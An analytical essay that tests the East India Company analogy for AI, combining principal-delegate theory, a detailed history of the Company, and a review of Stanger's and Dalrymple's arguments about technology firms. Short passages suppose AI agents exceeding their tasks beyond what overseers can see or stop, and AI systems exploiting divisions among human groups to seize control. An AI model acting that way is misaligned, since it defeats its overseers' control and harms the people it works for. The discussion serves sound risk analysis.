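# Whether the East India Company analogy applies to AI companies or to AI systems

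## Two readings of the analogy and the terms needed to separate them

The East India Company was an English, later British, trading corporation. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600, and it lasted until 1874. It began by buying spices and then textiles, and over two centuries it gained the right to coin money, built an army, set up a tax system and came to govern much of India. Historians use the term "company-state" for a chartered company that also governed, taxed and made war.

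Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) compare it to the Company in two ways. In the firm reading, AI developers, or technology firms more broadly, stand in the Company's place, and the worry is that they are gaining powers that belong to states. For example, the historian William Dalrymple writes in *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*, an essay DT Next carried in 2026, that SpaceX now accounts for around three-quarters of everything humanity puts into orbit, much as the Company controlled about three-quarters of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. In the system reading, AI systems themselves stand in the Company's place, as possible independent powers. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, warned on the Limitless podcast in 2025 that AI systems with a stake in human property could play human groups off against each other, as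 the Company did with the provinces of India.

One can hold either view without the other. A firm could gather state-like powers using software that does exactly what its owners want, and the software's obedience would probably make this easier. An AI system could also escape the control of a firm with no political ambitions.

People who use the firm reading compare the Company with different kinds of organisation, not all of which are AI companies or even firms. Dalrymple's cases include a chip maker (Nvidia) and a rocket company. On a Goalhanger history podcast, the journalist Karen Hao discusses similarities between the Company and OpenAI, which does build AI. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the political scientist Allison Stanger compares the Company's gradual takeover of the subcontinent with the rapid spread of DOGE through American public life. DOGE, the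 cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in Washington in 2025, was part of the US government.

### Principal and delegate

Both readings involve a relation between a principal, which assigns a task and grants the authority to carry it out, and a delegate, which acts on that authority. Economists and lawyers call the delegate an "agent". That word is now confusing because "AI agent" has a narrower meaning. It refers to an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, under limited human direction.

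*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the common-law relation between a principal and a delegate. Both consent to it. The delegate gains the power to change the principal's legal position, for instance by signing a contract that binds the principal, and the principal keeps a right of control. Agency law usually also concerns a third party, the outsider the delegate deals with, who has not agreed to anything about how the principal and delegate run their affairs.

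In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies this body of law, together with the economics of delegation, to AI agents. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back, or whether it may pass parts of the work to other agents. Most useful instructions leave such details open, because a principal who spelled out every step would have little reason to delegate.

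A delegate always has some room to stray. How much it has depends on how far its aims differ from the principal's, how much of its conduct the principal can observe, and how difficult or damaging it would be for the principal to remove it.

A small model shows how these interact. Suppose a departure from instructions is worth *g* to the delegate and does damage *d* to the principal. The principal notices it with probability *p*. If the principal dismisses the delegate, the delegate loses *L* and the principal loses *c*.

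- If *d* is greater than *c*, the principal dismisses the delegate whenever it notices the departure. A self-interested delegate then holds back as long as *pL* is greater than *g*, and better monitoring (a higher *p*) makes it behave better.
- If *d* is less than *c*, dismissal would hurt the principal more than the damage does. The principal puts up with the departure even if it sees everything, and a delegate that knows this can take *g* in the open.

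The model covers a single decision. A principal that expects further departures would also count the later damage in *d*, and might dismiss sooner. But the second case matters a good deal for the Company, because *c* grows as the principal comes to rely on the delegate. A financial stake in the delegate can also raise *c*. According to Common Dreams' report of Dalrymple's essay, about 40 per cent of members of Parliament held shares in the Company, and around one in 20 sat on its board. Members with shares would have lost money themselves if Parliament had removed the Company.

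Incentive design shapes the delegate's aims, monitoring increases what the principal can observe, and enforcement attaches consequences to getting caught. Kolt argues that all three of these usual remedies might fail with AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which work at unprecedented speed and scale. This argument is about the system reading, since a court can question a firm's directors, even secretive ones, and a legislature can fine their company.

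### The Company from London and from Bengal

Seen from London, the Company was a delegate that outgrew its charter. The state papers on British History Online record the grant of 1600 as a privilege of fifteen years to the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants. *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements* describes the Crown's right to revoke the charter on two years' notice if the Company appeared to harm the state. Linguistic DNA reproduces a February 1692 resolution by the House of Commons to ask the King to use a power of this kind and dissolve the Company on three years' warning. The Company lasted about 180 more years, so we can infer little about *c* from a right of removal on paper.

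How far the Company disobeyed is less clear than the word "outgrew" implies, because accounts of the original charter conflict. According to Dalrymple's essay, the charter authorised the Company from the start to found colonies and wage war. Stanger's *The AI Raj*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a narrower grant that let the Company set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commercial interests. The commentary in *Charter of the East India Company* favours the narrower version, since it contrasts the English charter with the explicit powers of war and diplomacy held by the Company's Dutch rival. Conquest went beyond the original mandate if Stanger is right, but if Dalrymple is, the Crown had agreed in advance to at least the possibility of it, and the fault lies partly with the Crown as principal.

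To rulers in Bengal, the Company was an outside power. They traded with it, used it in their quarrels with one another, and then could not remove it. They had not written its charter and could not revoke it. Patel's short version of the history describes the Company from this perspective. He says India had no single powerful ruler, so the Company could trade with one province, use that province's army against another, and conquer the country piece by piece. He was speaking off the cuff, and his summary leaves out a great deal, but the mechanism he describes does not require the Company to disobey London.

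London and Bengal therefore needed different remedies. London's problem was controlling the Company, so a more obedient Company would have solved it. Obedience would not have solved Bengal's problem, which was the Company's power, because even a perfectly obedient Company would have kept that power and used it for London. In legal terms, Bengal was the third party, and a principal can discipline its delegate without helping the third party.

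Either reading can borrow either view, which makes four possible arguments.

| | The view from London: a delegate | The view from Bengal: an outside power |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reading** | A state licenses or relies on a firm, and the firm takes over powers that the state meant to keep. | A country depends on foreign firms for its information systems and infrastructure, and can no longer govern without them. |
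| **System reading** | A developer or user gives an AI agent a task, and the agent goes beyond it in ways that they cannot see or cannot afford to stop. | Human groups deal separately with AI systems, and the systems use the divisions among them to gain control. |

Dalrymple's essay mostly makes the top-left argument, that Parliament let a company become too powerful and eventually acted. *India's Second Colonization*, from StratNews Global, moves Stanger's argument to the top right and warns that foreign control of information flows, digital infrastructure and monetary systems could hollow out India's sovereignty from within. Kolt's case does not depend on the Company analogy, but his example of a user with $100,000 belongs at the bottom left. Patel's argument belongs at the bottom right.

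The historian Yuval Noah Harari is harder to place. The Next Web (2026) reports his reply to an Argentine proposal for companies that AI systems could run without a human board, in which case the firm and the system would be the same thing. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari answered that this company had burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire. Jayakarta, on Java, corresponds to Bengal in the table. But Harari also objects that the plan leaves no clearly accountable human, which is a complaint about who answers for a delegate.

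### Accident, misuse and structure

The two readings divide the dangers of AI differently than researchers who study those dangers do. The common division used to be between misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for harmful ends, such as a fraudster who fakes a voice. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and hits something.

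Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a Lawfare article, that this pair covers only the last step in a chain of causes. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises from incentives and dependence among many actors, with no single fault or bad intent. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or hardly at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to spread a war that most governments entered for defensive reasons. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the harm while working as their builders intended.

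They tell the categories apart by asking whose behaviour one would change. For misuse, the answer is the malicious user, and for an accident it is the engineer, who should have been more patient, competent or cautious. In a structural case, changing any one person's behaviour leaves the risk about the same.

A misaligned AI agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, fits this scheme awkwardly. Strictly by the definition, misalignment is an accident. But the car in the example above only misreads the road, and it does not then look for another way to hit the pedestrian. A misaligned agent can plan, and if someone blocks one route to its goal, it may try another. Its conduct then looks more like misuse, but without a human misuser. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test does not cover this case, because the single "agent" whose behaviour it would change is always a person.

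*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) revises this scheme by sorting risks according to what bears primary responsibility: humans in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and the interaction of many parts in systemic risk. This last category is close to structural risk. Accidents are no longer a main category but one of several factors that make the other risks worse. Grey and Segerie concede that the categories overlap, and they cite an analysis of over 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

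The system reading is mainly about misalignment, since an AI system with exactly the aims its makers intended would not be an independent power. Structure also matters in Patel's version, where the systems succeed because the humans compete with each other. The firm reading does not require misalignment. It falls under misuse if executives deliberately use AI to take control, and under structure if governments and customers drift into dependence on a firm that merely sells them what they ask for.

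The main concern here is power concentration, which means that a small group gains control over others that existing checks cannot reverse. Grey and Segerie classify this as a systemic risk, one that no single actor intended. That seems too narrow, because a group can gain such control deliberately or by accident.

Investigation can also change a case's category, as when a failure first blamed on an AI system turns out to be largely the fault of the company and its market. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief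 executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

### Five questions for every case

Five questions sort out which argument a given case supports.

1. Who is the Company? It may be a firm, an AI system, or a corporation that AI systems run.
2. Who is the principal? For a firm it may be a state or the shareholders, and for an AI agent a developer or a user. Seen from Bengal, the party at risk is not the principal at all.
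3. How did power grow? A principal can grant it, a delegate can seize it, and customers can hand it over a little at a time by coming to depend on a supplier.
4. What could check it? For a principal, this turns on what it can observe and on the cost of removal. Outsiders have to rely on other means, such as alliances among themselves or a rival supplier.
5. What remedy follows? Parliament could take the government of India away from the Company, and a state could in principle do something similar to an AI firm. If the trouble lies in an AI system's aims, a change of owner leaves those aims as they were.

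## The East India Company, 1600 to 1874: who gave orders and who broke them

Orders in the Company passed through three links. The Crown, and later Parliament, granted powers to the directors in London. The directors instructed their "servants" in India, the Company's word for its civil and military employees. British officers commanded the sepoys, the Indian soldiers who made up most of the army. People broke orders at every link. Ministers usually responded by bargaining with the directors, the directors usually accepted what their servants had already done, and officers sometimes used artillery against the sepoys.

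### From the Crown and Parliament to the directors

The charter of 1600 gave the Company a monopoly of English trade from the Cape of Good Hope east to the Straits of Magellan. Writers disagree about whether it also allowed conquest, but later charters make the dispute less important. In 1661 Charles II gave the Company the right to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and in 1683 he added the right to raise armies. In 1686, some seventy years before the Company conquered Bengal, its directors in London ordered an expedition against the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India. The Company lost and had to pay the emperor, Aurangzeb, a fine of 150,000 rupees before he let it trade again.

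The shareholders elected the 24 directors, and the Crown had no seat among them. The government's main leverage over the Company was its monopoly, which ran for limited terms. Ministers charged for extending it, often by requiring a loan to the state, so they examined the Company closely but only periodically, and focused mainly on its finances. In 1698 Parliament gave a rival company the same trade in return for a loan of £2 million. When the two companies merged in 1709, the government lost the one competitor it could have used against the directors.

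The directors also tried to influence the people who were supposed to oversee them. According to Dalrymple's essay in DT Next, the Company was exposed in 1693 for using its shares to buy influence with ministers and members of Parliament. A parliamentary inquiry found it guilty of bribery and insider trading. The Company then became more discreet, backing friendly candidates, and over the years more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament.

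### From the directors to their servants

The Company had three headquarters in India, called presidencies, at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay. Each had a governor and a council of senior servants. The directors told them what to buy, what to spend and whom to appoint, and relied on written records to check the results. Each council sent home minutes of its debates, including dissenting members' reasons. According to Dalrymple's essay, the London office that received these records had as few as 35 staff for much of the eighteenth century.

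Mail between India and Britain took months. Robert Clive won the battle of Plassey, in Bengal, on 23 June 1757. Vice-Admiral Charles Watson, who commanded the royal squadron there, wrote his account on 16 July and died a month later. His successor sent it on with a covering letter of 20 August, and The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, printed it on 14 February 1758, almost eight months after the battle. A reply had to make the same voyage back, so a governor who asked permission could expect to wait more than a year for an answer.

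The directors had a fairly good chance of noticing a departure from instructions (*p* in the earlier model) because their servants wrote so much down. But a war was usually over by the time the directors learned of it, and they could decide only whether to keep the proceeds.

The Company paid its servants small salaries, and the directors let them make up for this by trading on their own account within Asia, as long as they left the trade with Europe to the Company. The Gazette printed terms under which the Nawab of Bengal, who governed in the Mughal emperor's name but in practice ruled the province, let goods with an English pass cross his territory free of tolls. These passes were meant for the Company's own trade, but servants used them for their private goods, and some sold them to Indian merchants. In 1763 a later Nawab, Mir Qasim, responded by abolishing the tolls for everybody, which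 took away the servants' advantage, and the Calcutta council went to war with him.

The directors had not asked for this war, and in February 1764 they banned their servants from Bengal's inland trade. The next year Clive, who had returned to Bengal as governor, set up a society that gave senior servants a monopoly on salt. The directors ordered him to end it, and it wound up its business in 1768. They had also sent covenants in which servants promised not to take large presents from Indian rulers. The covenants reached Calcutta in January 1765, around the time a Nawab died. The councillors did not sign them until they had collected presents from his successor.

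### Plassey

Siraj-ud-Daula became Nawab of Bengal in April 1756, when he was about 23. The English and the French were both strengthening their forts there in case of war with each other, and he ordered them to stop. The English council at Calcutta replied that it was only repairing a wharf. He captured the city on 20 June.

*Bengal in 1756-57*, a collection of documents edited by S. C. Hill, includes a letter by Pierre Renault, head of the French settlement at Chandernagore. Renault thought the English had brought this on themselves. He wrote that they had joined a plot to keep Siraj-ud-Daula from the succession and had sold protection at a high price to the new Nawab's enemies. Renault was a rival asking for a bigger garrison, so he had reasons to make Bengal sound dangerous. The directors did take up the charge about selling protection, in a letter of March 1759, nearly three years after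 the event.

The Company's council at Madras sent Clive to recover Calcutta. People discussing AI takeover online sometimes say that the Company told him to set up a modest trading post and keep out of local politics, and that he simply disobeyed and conquered Bengal.

His orders from Madras, dated 13 October 1756, were close to the opposite. He was to ask the Company's surviving councillors in Bengal for a draft of the treaty they wanted and a plan for the military operations that would force the Nawab to sign it. If he thought their plans too slow or ineffective, he was to try to change their minds. If he failed, he could do whatever he judged best for the Company and send his reasons afterwards.

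On the same day the Madras committee wrote to those councillors that retaking Calcutta should "by no means be the end of this undertaking". It wanted all the Company's old privileges restored and its losses repaid, because otherwise the expedition would only add to its costs. The committee also suggested something close to a coup, eight months before Plassey. It saw great advantage in joining with any powers in Bengal who disliked the Nawab's government or had "pretensions to the Nabobship", meaning a claim to his position.

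On 11 October Clive had also written to the directors' Secret Committee in London that he hoped not only to retake Calcutta but to leave the Company's estate in Bengal in a better and more lasting condition than ever. He wrote to his father that he was going "with great forces and great authority".

Clive did have one strict order, which was that if news of war with France came and Madras recalled him, he was to leave enough men to defend Calcutta and bring the rest back at once, whatever the gentlemen of Bengal said. He disliked this prospect from the start, and told a correspondent that he feared a recall more than the Nawab's army. When the war came, he used his troops to take Chandernagore from the French in March 1757, then stayed in Bengal although Madras wanted him back. This is the clearest order he broke, and if he had obeyed it there would have been no battle at Plassey. But the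 order was about where the Company's troops should be, and he broke it to pursue the larger aim the same council had given him.

It was also unclear who outranked whom. Before the expedition sailed, the Madras council argued over whether the men who had lost Calcutta still had any authority. Charles Manningham, one of those men, said that an Act of Parliament had made them governor and council. Robert Orme, with Clive's agreement, answered that he had never seen this Act and was impatient to see it. The council compromised by giving the Bengal councillors authority and Clive the power to overrule them. Clive held a royal commission as lieutenant-colonel as well as his Company post, and Watson answered to the Admiralty and to neither council.

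According to Watson's report in The Gazette, Mir Jafar, one of the Nawab's principal generals, revealed the plot against the Nawab to William Watts, a Company councillor. Watts's letters of 26 and 28 April put it before the committee in Calcutta, which agreed within days to support Mir Jafar. Watson, the senior Crown officer on the spot, backed the Company rather than restraining it. He defended the decision on the grounds that the Nawab was evading the peace he had signed in February and had invited a French army into Bengal. He also garrisoned Chandernagore with his own men so that Clive could take more Europeans with him, and lent a lieutenant, seven midshipmen and fifty seamen to serve as gunners.

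Watson did refuse to sign a false treaty. A merchant called Omichund had threatened to expose the plot unless he got a large share of the treasure. Clive proposed two treaties, a real one on white paper and a false one on red paper that promised Omichund his money. Because Watson would not sign, somebody forged his name on the false one. Clive told the House of Commons in 1773 that a conversation with Watson had given him enough authority.

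On 21 June Clive asked his officers whether they should attack at once. Thirteen of the twenty, including Clive, voted against it. About an hour later he changed his mind and ordered the army across the river. Some 3,000 men then faced an army that most accounts put at about 50,000, but Mir Jafar and another general, Rai Durlabh, kept their troops out of the fighting. Watson estimated the remaining force at about 20,000. He counted about nineteen Europeans and thirty sepoys killed and wounded, and thought that few of the enemy had died. Even the final advance began against orders, when Major Kilpatrick moved up on the French guns while Clive was resting. Clive reprimanded him and then took over the attack.

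Mir Jafar became Nawab and found he had promised more than the treasury held. He agreed to pay half quickly and the rest in three yearly instalments. Clive personally received £234,000, which no Company rule then forbade. The directors made Clive governor of Bengal.

Parliament took up the matter fifteen years later. The House of Commons' Select Committee on the Company's affairs complained that it could not get through all its material, however hard it worked. *Memoirs of Lord Clive*, John Malcolm's nineteenth-century biography, covers the resolutions that General Burgoyne moved against Clive and the votes of 1773. The House accepted that Clive had taken the £234,000 and then voted that he had done great and meritorious services to his country.

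Historians still disagree about who made the plot. P. J. Marshall, in *Bengal: The British Bridgehead* (1987), stresses the quarrels at the Nawab's court, which gave the British their opportunity. Sushil Chaudhury, in *The Prelude to Empire* (2000), thinks the British were the main instigators and that Company servants wanted to rescue their struggling private trade. In both accounts, the initiative came from people in Bengal. The directors complained for decades about the cost of wars, which may be the source of the story that they ordered their servants to avoid politics. But the surviving instructions for Plassey are evidence against such an order. Plassey therefore shows what can happen when a principal gives a distant delegate a broad aim, wide discretion and an army, and is a poor example of a delegate ignoring a clear prohibition.

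### Bengal's revenue, the famine and the loan

In 1764 the Company defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, at Buxar. The National Army Museum says around 7,000 Company troops faced nearly 40,000, and credits their victory to European training and weapons. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Formally, this made the Company his delegate. The Company stopped paying him in the early 1770s, after he had moved to Delhi under the protection of its Maratha rivals, and he had no means of taking the diwani back.

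The grant led shareholders in London to vote themselves larger dividends, and in 1767 ministers got the Company to pay the state £400,000 a year. H. V. Bowen's *Revenue and Reform* (1991) finds that politicians of these years wanted a share of Bengal's revenue much more than they wanted responsibility for Bengal. Once the Treasury was taking its share, it too would lose money if the Company's rule there collapsed.

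The rains failed in 1769, and the famine that followed killed perhaps a fifth of the people of Bengal, according to Dalrymple's essay. Other estimates run to a third, or ten million. The Company went on collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported to the directors that net revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, and admitted that the collectors had used violence to keep it up. Nobody in London had ordered the collectors to starve anyone, but the directors wanted revenue and the collectors' careers depended on supplying it. The taxpayers had no influence over the directors or the collectors.

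The Company ran out of money in 1772. Its military costs had grown with its territory. Its employees in Bengal had also drawn bills on the London office for over £1 million, far more than the directors had allowed, often to send private fortunes home. On 8 June 1772 Alexander Fordyce, a banker who had speculated heavily in Company stock, vanished and left debts of £550,000. The credit crisis that followed spread from London to the rest of Europe, and by the autumn the directors were asking for a rescue. In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and let it ship its unsold tea straight to America, where colonists threw some of it into Boston harbour that December.

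Removing the Company would have hurt Parliament more than the Company's misrule did (*c* greater than *d* in the earlier model). Members of Parliament knew a good deal by then about what had happened in Bengal, but they still paid because public credit depended heavily on the Company's stock.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that merchants would always govern badly. A sovereign gains when the country it rules is rich, because it can collect more tax. A company of merchants wants to buy that country's goods cheaply and sell them at a high price at home, so it gains by holding the producers down. Smith expected the directors to keep thinking as merchants after they became sovereigns. The company's employees had even less reason to care about the country, because they meant to make a fortune and leave, after which even an earthquake there would not affect them.

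Smith thought it foolish to expect clerks ten thousand miles away to stop trading for themselves just because their employers ordered it. He blamed their situation, which would now be called a structural risk, rather than their characters, and said their loudest critics would probably have done the same.

### Troops that Indian rulers paid for

The Company got Indian rulers to pay for much of its army through subsidiary alliances, treaties under which it stationed troops in a ruler's territory to protect him at his expense. Under Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, these treaties usually required the ruler to stop dealing independently with other powers, dismiss other European officers and accept a British representative, the Resident, at his court.

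A ruler who paid for the Company's regiments could seldom also afford a large army, so he reduced his own. He then depended on the Company for protection against his neighbours, and sometimes against his own subjects. The payment stayed the same when the harvest was bad. When he fell behind, the Company took districts from him in place of cash, which left him with less revenue for the next payment and for soldiers who would obey him. Oudh, for example, a large state up the Ganges from Bengal, paid for a Company brigade from the 1770s, gave up about half its territory in 1801, and lost the rest when the Company annexed it in 1856.

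The historian Edward Ingram writes that the Company's principal export was men, and that its largest army was stationed in Oudh, whose ruler paid for it. In his view, the officers organised the army to give each of them an equal chance of making a fortune, rather than to fight efficiently. Henry Dundas, the minister who supervised the Company, tried to reduce the officers' allowances, but Wellesley resisted.

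A ruler in this position had nominally hired some soldiers from the Company. In practice he could not dismiss them, because by then they made up most of his defence and took their orders from Calcutta. The treaties provided for most of this, so the Company could do it without breaking its word to him.

### Officers and sepoys

Officers and sepoys lived in the same camp, and a court martial could meet within days, so distance did not hinder control within a regiment. The Company nevertheless lost India because its officers lost control of their sepoys.

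In 1766, when Clive cut an allowance that Mir Jafar had doubled, some 200 European officers in Bengal agreed to resign together. Clive suppressed the movement. A court martial dismissed Sir Robert Fletcher, the most senior officer involved, but the Company later took him back and he commanded the army at Madras.

Sepoys who disobeyed had no such prospects. At Vellore in 1806, they rose against new rules that changed their turbans and banned caste marks on duty, and hundreds of men died. The directors recalled the governor of Madras and his commander-in-chief over the mutiny. In 1824, sepoys at Barrackpore, near Calcutta, refused to march to a war in Burma until the army dealt with their grievances over transport, and the army fired on them with artillery. Christina Welsch, a historian of the Company's armies, emphasises the sharp inequality between white officers and the Indian soldiers under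 them. She also argues that the army had so much influence that the Company's rule at times approached a "stratocracy", a state run by its army.

The Bengal regiments drew heavily on high-caste Hindus from Oudh and nearby districts. *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia entry, links this shared background to their part in the 1857 mutiny. Many sepoys resented the annexation of Oudh the year before and a new rule that required recruits to serve overseas. Then a rumour spread that the new rifle cartridges, which soldiers tore open with their teeth, were greased with cow and pig fat. Regiments at Meerut mutinied on 10 May, and most of the Bengal army joined them or was disarmed first. Some British officers, who saw their men every day, vouched for them until the day they mutinied.

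Popular sources put the Company's army at 200,000 or 260,000 men, but the figures belong to different dates. Dalrymple's essay gives 200,000 for 1803, and World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company* puts the eventual size at over 250,000. The figures in *Indian Army* for the three presidencies add up to 18,230 men in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805, so 200,000 looks too high for 1803 unless it includes irregulars or regiments of the British Army. Returns from just before the rebellion of 1857 list about 264,000 Indian soldiers, including local contingents, plus about 39,500 British troops and 39,000 military police. About 155,000 is therefore the better figure for the period of Wellesley's conquests, and about 260,000 is right for the Indian troops of 1857.

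### How Parliament took control back

| Year | Step | Years after Plassey |
|---|---|---|
| 1765 | The emperor grants the Company the diwani | 8 |
| 1773 | The Regulating Act creates a governor-general and council, and Parliament lends £1.4 million | 16 |
| 1784 | The India Act puts ministers above the directors | 27 |
| 1813 | Parliament ends the monopoly, except for tea and the China trade | 56 |
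| 1833 | Parliament ends the Company's trade altogether | 76 |
| 1857 | The Bengal army rebels | 100 |
| 1858 | The Crown takes over the government of India | 101 |
| 1874 | The Company dissolves | 117 |

The act of 1773 mostly gave ministers more information, by requiring the directors to show them the political and financial letters they received from India. It also made Hastings the first governor-general and created a council to check him, but did not settle who should prevail when they disagreed. Hastings had one vote in the council of five, and three members who had come out from London outvoted him for two years.

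The act of 1784 went much further. It set up a Board of Control, whose ministers could read the Company's political correspondence and alter the directors' orders. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. Parliament also declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the wish, honour and policy of the nation. It barred the governor-general from starting a war without authority from London unless the other side had begun hostilities or was preparing for them.

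Wellesley then conquered more territory than any governor before him. The Company had about 57,000 Indian troops in 1796, and by 1805 its armies had grown to around 154,500 men. The government replaced him that year but kept nearly all the territory he had taken. His wars are a better example than Plassey of a delegate overriding a prohibition, because the act of 1784 was explicit, unlike the vague letter Clive carried in 1756. Even so, some ministers in London sympathised with Wellesley's aims, and he could usually find a hostile act or a French intrigue that seemed to bring a war within the act's exceptions.

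Prosecution did not work either. The trial of Hastings for his conduct in India opened before about 170 lords in February 1788. The politician Edmund Burke led the case against him for seven years, but the Lords acquitted him.

The later acts removed the Company's business in stages. British merchants outside London had lobbied against the monopoly, and they got most of what they wanted in 1813. From 1833 the Company only governed, on behalf of the Crown, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10.5 per cent out of Indian taxes. Parliament reserved the right to buy them out from 1874, which is why the Company survived for sixteen years after losing its army and territory.

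Dalrymple writes that Parliament took 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to tame the Company, but the length depends on what counts as control. Ministers had the legal power to overrule the directors by 1784, 27 years after Plassey. They did not remove the Company from government until 1858, when it was already largely an arm of the state under their direction. The rebellion completed a transfer that was well under way. The change in 1858 meant less for Indian taxpayers than for the directors because, as Dalrymple concedes, economic exploitation in the service of British interests continued much as before.

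### Whether the Company was ever only a trader

In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern argues that the Company was already a political body in the seventeenth century, when it governed towns such as Madras and Bombay, taxed and judged their inhabitants and negotiated with Asian rulers. He rejects the usual account, in which a trading company became a government after Plassey. Bowen puts the break later. His *The Business of Empire* (2006) follows the London office from 1756 to 1833 as it built up the committees and records it needed to run an empire, while the state tightened its supervision. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem. Stern shows that the directors had long thought of themselves as rulers, but governing a province with tens of millions of people was a very different task from governing a few port towns.

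*Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, examines why states allowed this. European governments could not send much power across an ocean, so they deliberately gave companies the right to do it for them, as the Dutch did with their own East India Company. On their account, the arrangement failed as the companies' commercial aims conflicted with their governing duties, and as Europeans came to believe that only states should wage war and rule. This suggests that the Crown knew the risks when it granted the Company power, whereas in the usual story the Company outwitted a careless Crown.

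Scholars disagree more directly about private trade. In *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (1996), the sociologist Julia Adams found that the Dutch company's directors kept some control over their servants as long as the servants depended on them to get their gains home. That control decayed when the English company grew and gave Dutch servants another channel for their private profits. Emily Erikson judges disobedience more favourably in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014). Using records of more than 4,500 English voyages, she shows that captains who made detours to trade for themselves found new ports and passed on what they learned. This expanded the English company's network, and she attributes much of the company's commercial success to the freedom it allowed its captains.

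Both can be right, because Adams measures the directors' control and Erikson measures how well the trade did. A principal may lose control of a delegate and still profit from what the delegate does. But Erikson's evidence is about sea captains, whose detours could enrich the Company as well as themselves. The councillors at Calcutta had an army, and when they went to war with Mir Qasim over tolls on their private goods, people in Bengal suffered most of the harm.

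## Stanger and Dalrymple: technology firms in the Company's place

Allison Stanger and William Dalrymple both argue that technology firms are now taking on public functions similar to the Company's, but without the army that backed the Company. They disagree about what to do about it. Dalrymple wants the state to control the firms, as Parliament eventually controlled the Company, while Stanger distrusts a state that oversees AI in secret almost as much as she distrusts the firms.

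### Stanger's two essays

Stanger has made her case twice in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *The AI Raj* dates from September 2025, when the Berkman Klein Center announced it. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* followed on 7 September 2026 and refers to the earlier essay.

Stanger's essay, long passages of which are reprinted in (Roughly) Daily's blog post *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*, is about how a firm comes to do a government's work. In her account, the Company had the right to mint money for the Crown by 1677 and collected the taxes of some 20 million people from 1765, and at each stage its commercial success became the argument for giving it more power. She thinks AI firms are going through the same process in months, because they can change communications, finance and administration through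 software updates. She worries about information, infrastructure and money, and her examples are, respectively, Meta, SpaceX's satellite internet service Starlink, and World Liberty Financial, the Trump organisation's cryptocurrency venture. Only the first area depends much on AI, since Starlink and a cryptocurrency would work the same way without language models.

Stanger's main modern case is DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting office. It started with access to federal payment systems, supposedly to look for waste, and within weeks there were reports that its staff could alter government databases, including Social Security records. DOGE was a government office, so it is weak evidence that firms are replacing governments, though better evidence of how quickly access to a computer system turns into control over it.

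*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays by political scientists, develops this second point. One contributor, Alina Utrata, calls it computer capture. A lobbyist has to persuade an official to act, but someone who controls the payment system can stop a payment without persuading anybody. Firms that host government computing could in principle do the same. Amazon's cloud business claimed over 6,000 government agencies as customers in 2020, and three American firms hold 63 per cent of the world cloud market. Utrata claims only that a cloud firm might threaten to use this power against a government, not that one has used it.

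Stanger also says that the Company's rise was so gradual that few contemporaries noticed it. This is doubtful for the period that matters most, since British ministers were taking a share of Bengal's revenue within two years of the grant of 1765. If inattention was the problem, publicity about today's firms should help a good deal, but it will help much less if governments already know what is happening and profit from it.

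Her second essay is about the structure of the AI industry. The same firm trains a model, owns the computers it runs on and sets the rules for using it, and can change those rules at any time. A user who has spent months correcting and informing one firm's system cannot take that history to a competitor. She calls this arrangement authoritarian regardless of the intentions of the people in charge. *The Invisible Charter*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, applies a similar argument to countries, which build on foreign models they cannot audit, copy or refuse. It describes a sequence in which technical reliance gives the supplier power to set norms, and the country eventually loses control over how its people think and decide.

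### Choke points and soldiers

In *The Anarchy*, his 2019 history of the Company, Dalrymple called modern corporations "tame beasts" by comparison, in a passage that History News Network reproduces. In an August 2026 *New York Times* essay, reprinted by DT Next, he looks back on his earlier writing as the product of a more innocent age. He still concedes that technology firms have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. But he argues that they control choke points, the places in a network that everyone has to pass through, and that armed forces have come to depend on these firms.

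The Dutch East India Company carried about 72 per cent of the sea trade around the Cape of Good Hope in the 1710s. SpaceX launches three-quarters of what goes into orbit, up from under 10 per cent in 2014, and owns almost two-thirds of all working spacecraft. These shares are a fairly good guide to the cost of removal (*c* in the earlier model), because a government that falls out with SpaceX has to find another way to reach orbit.

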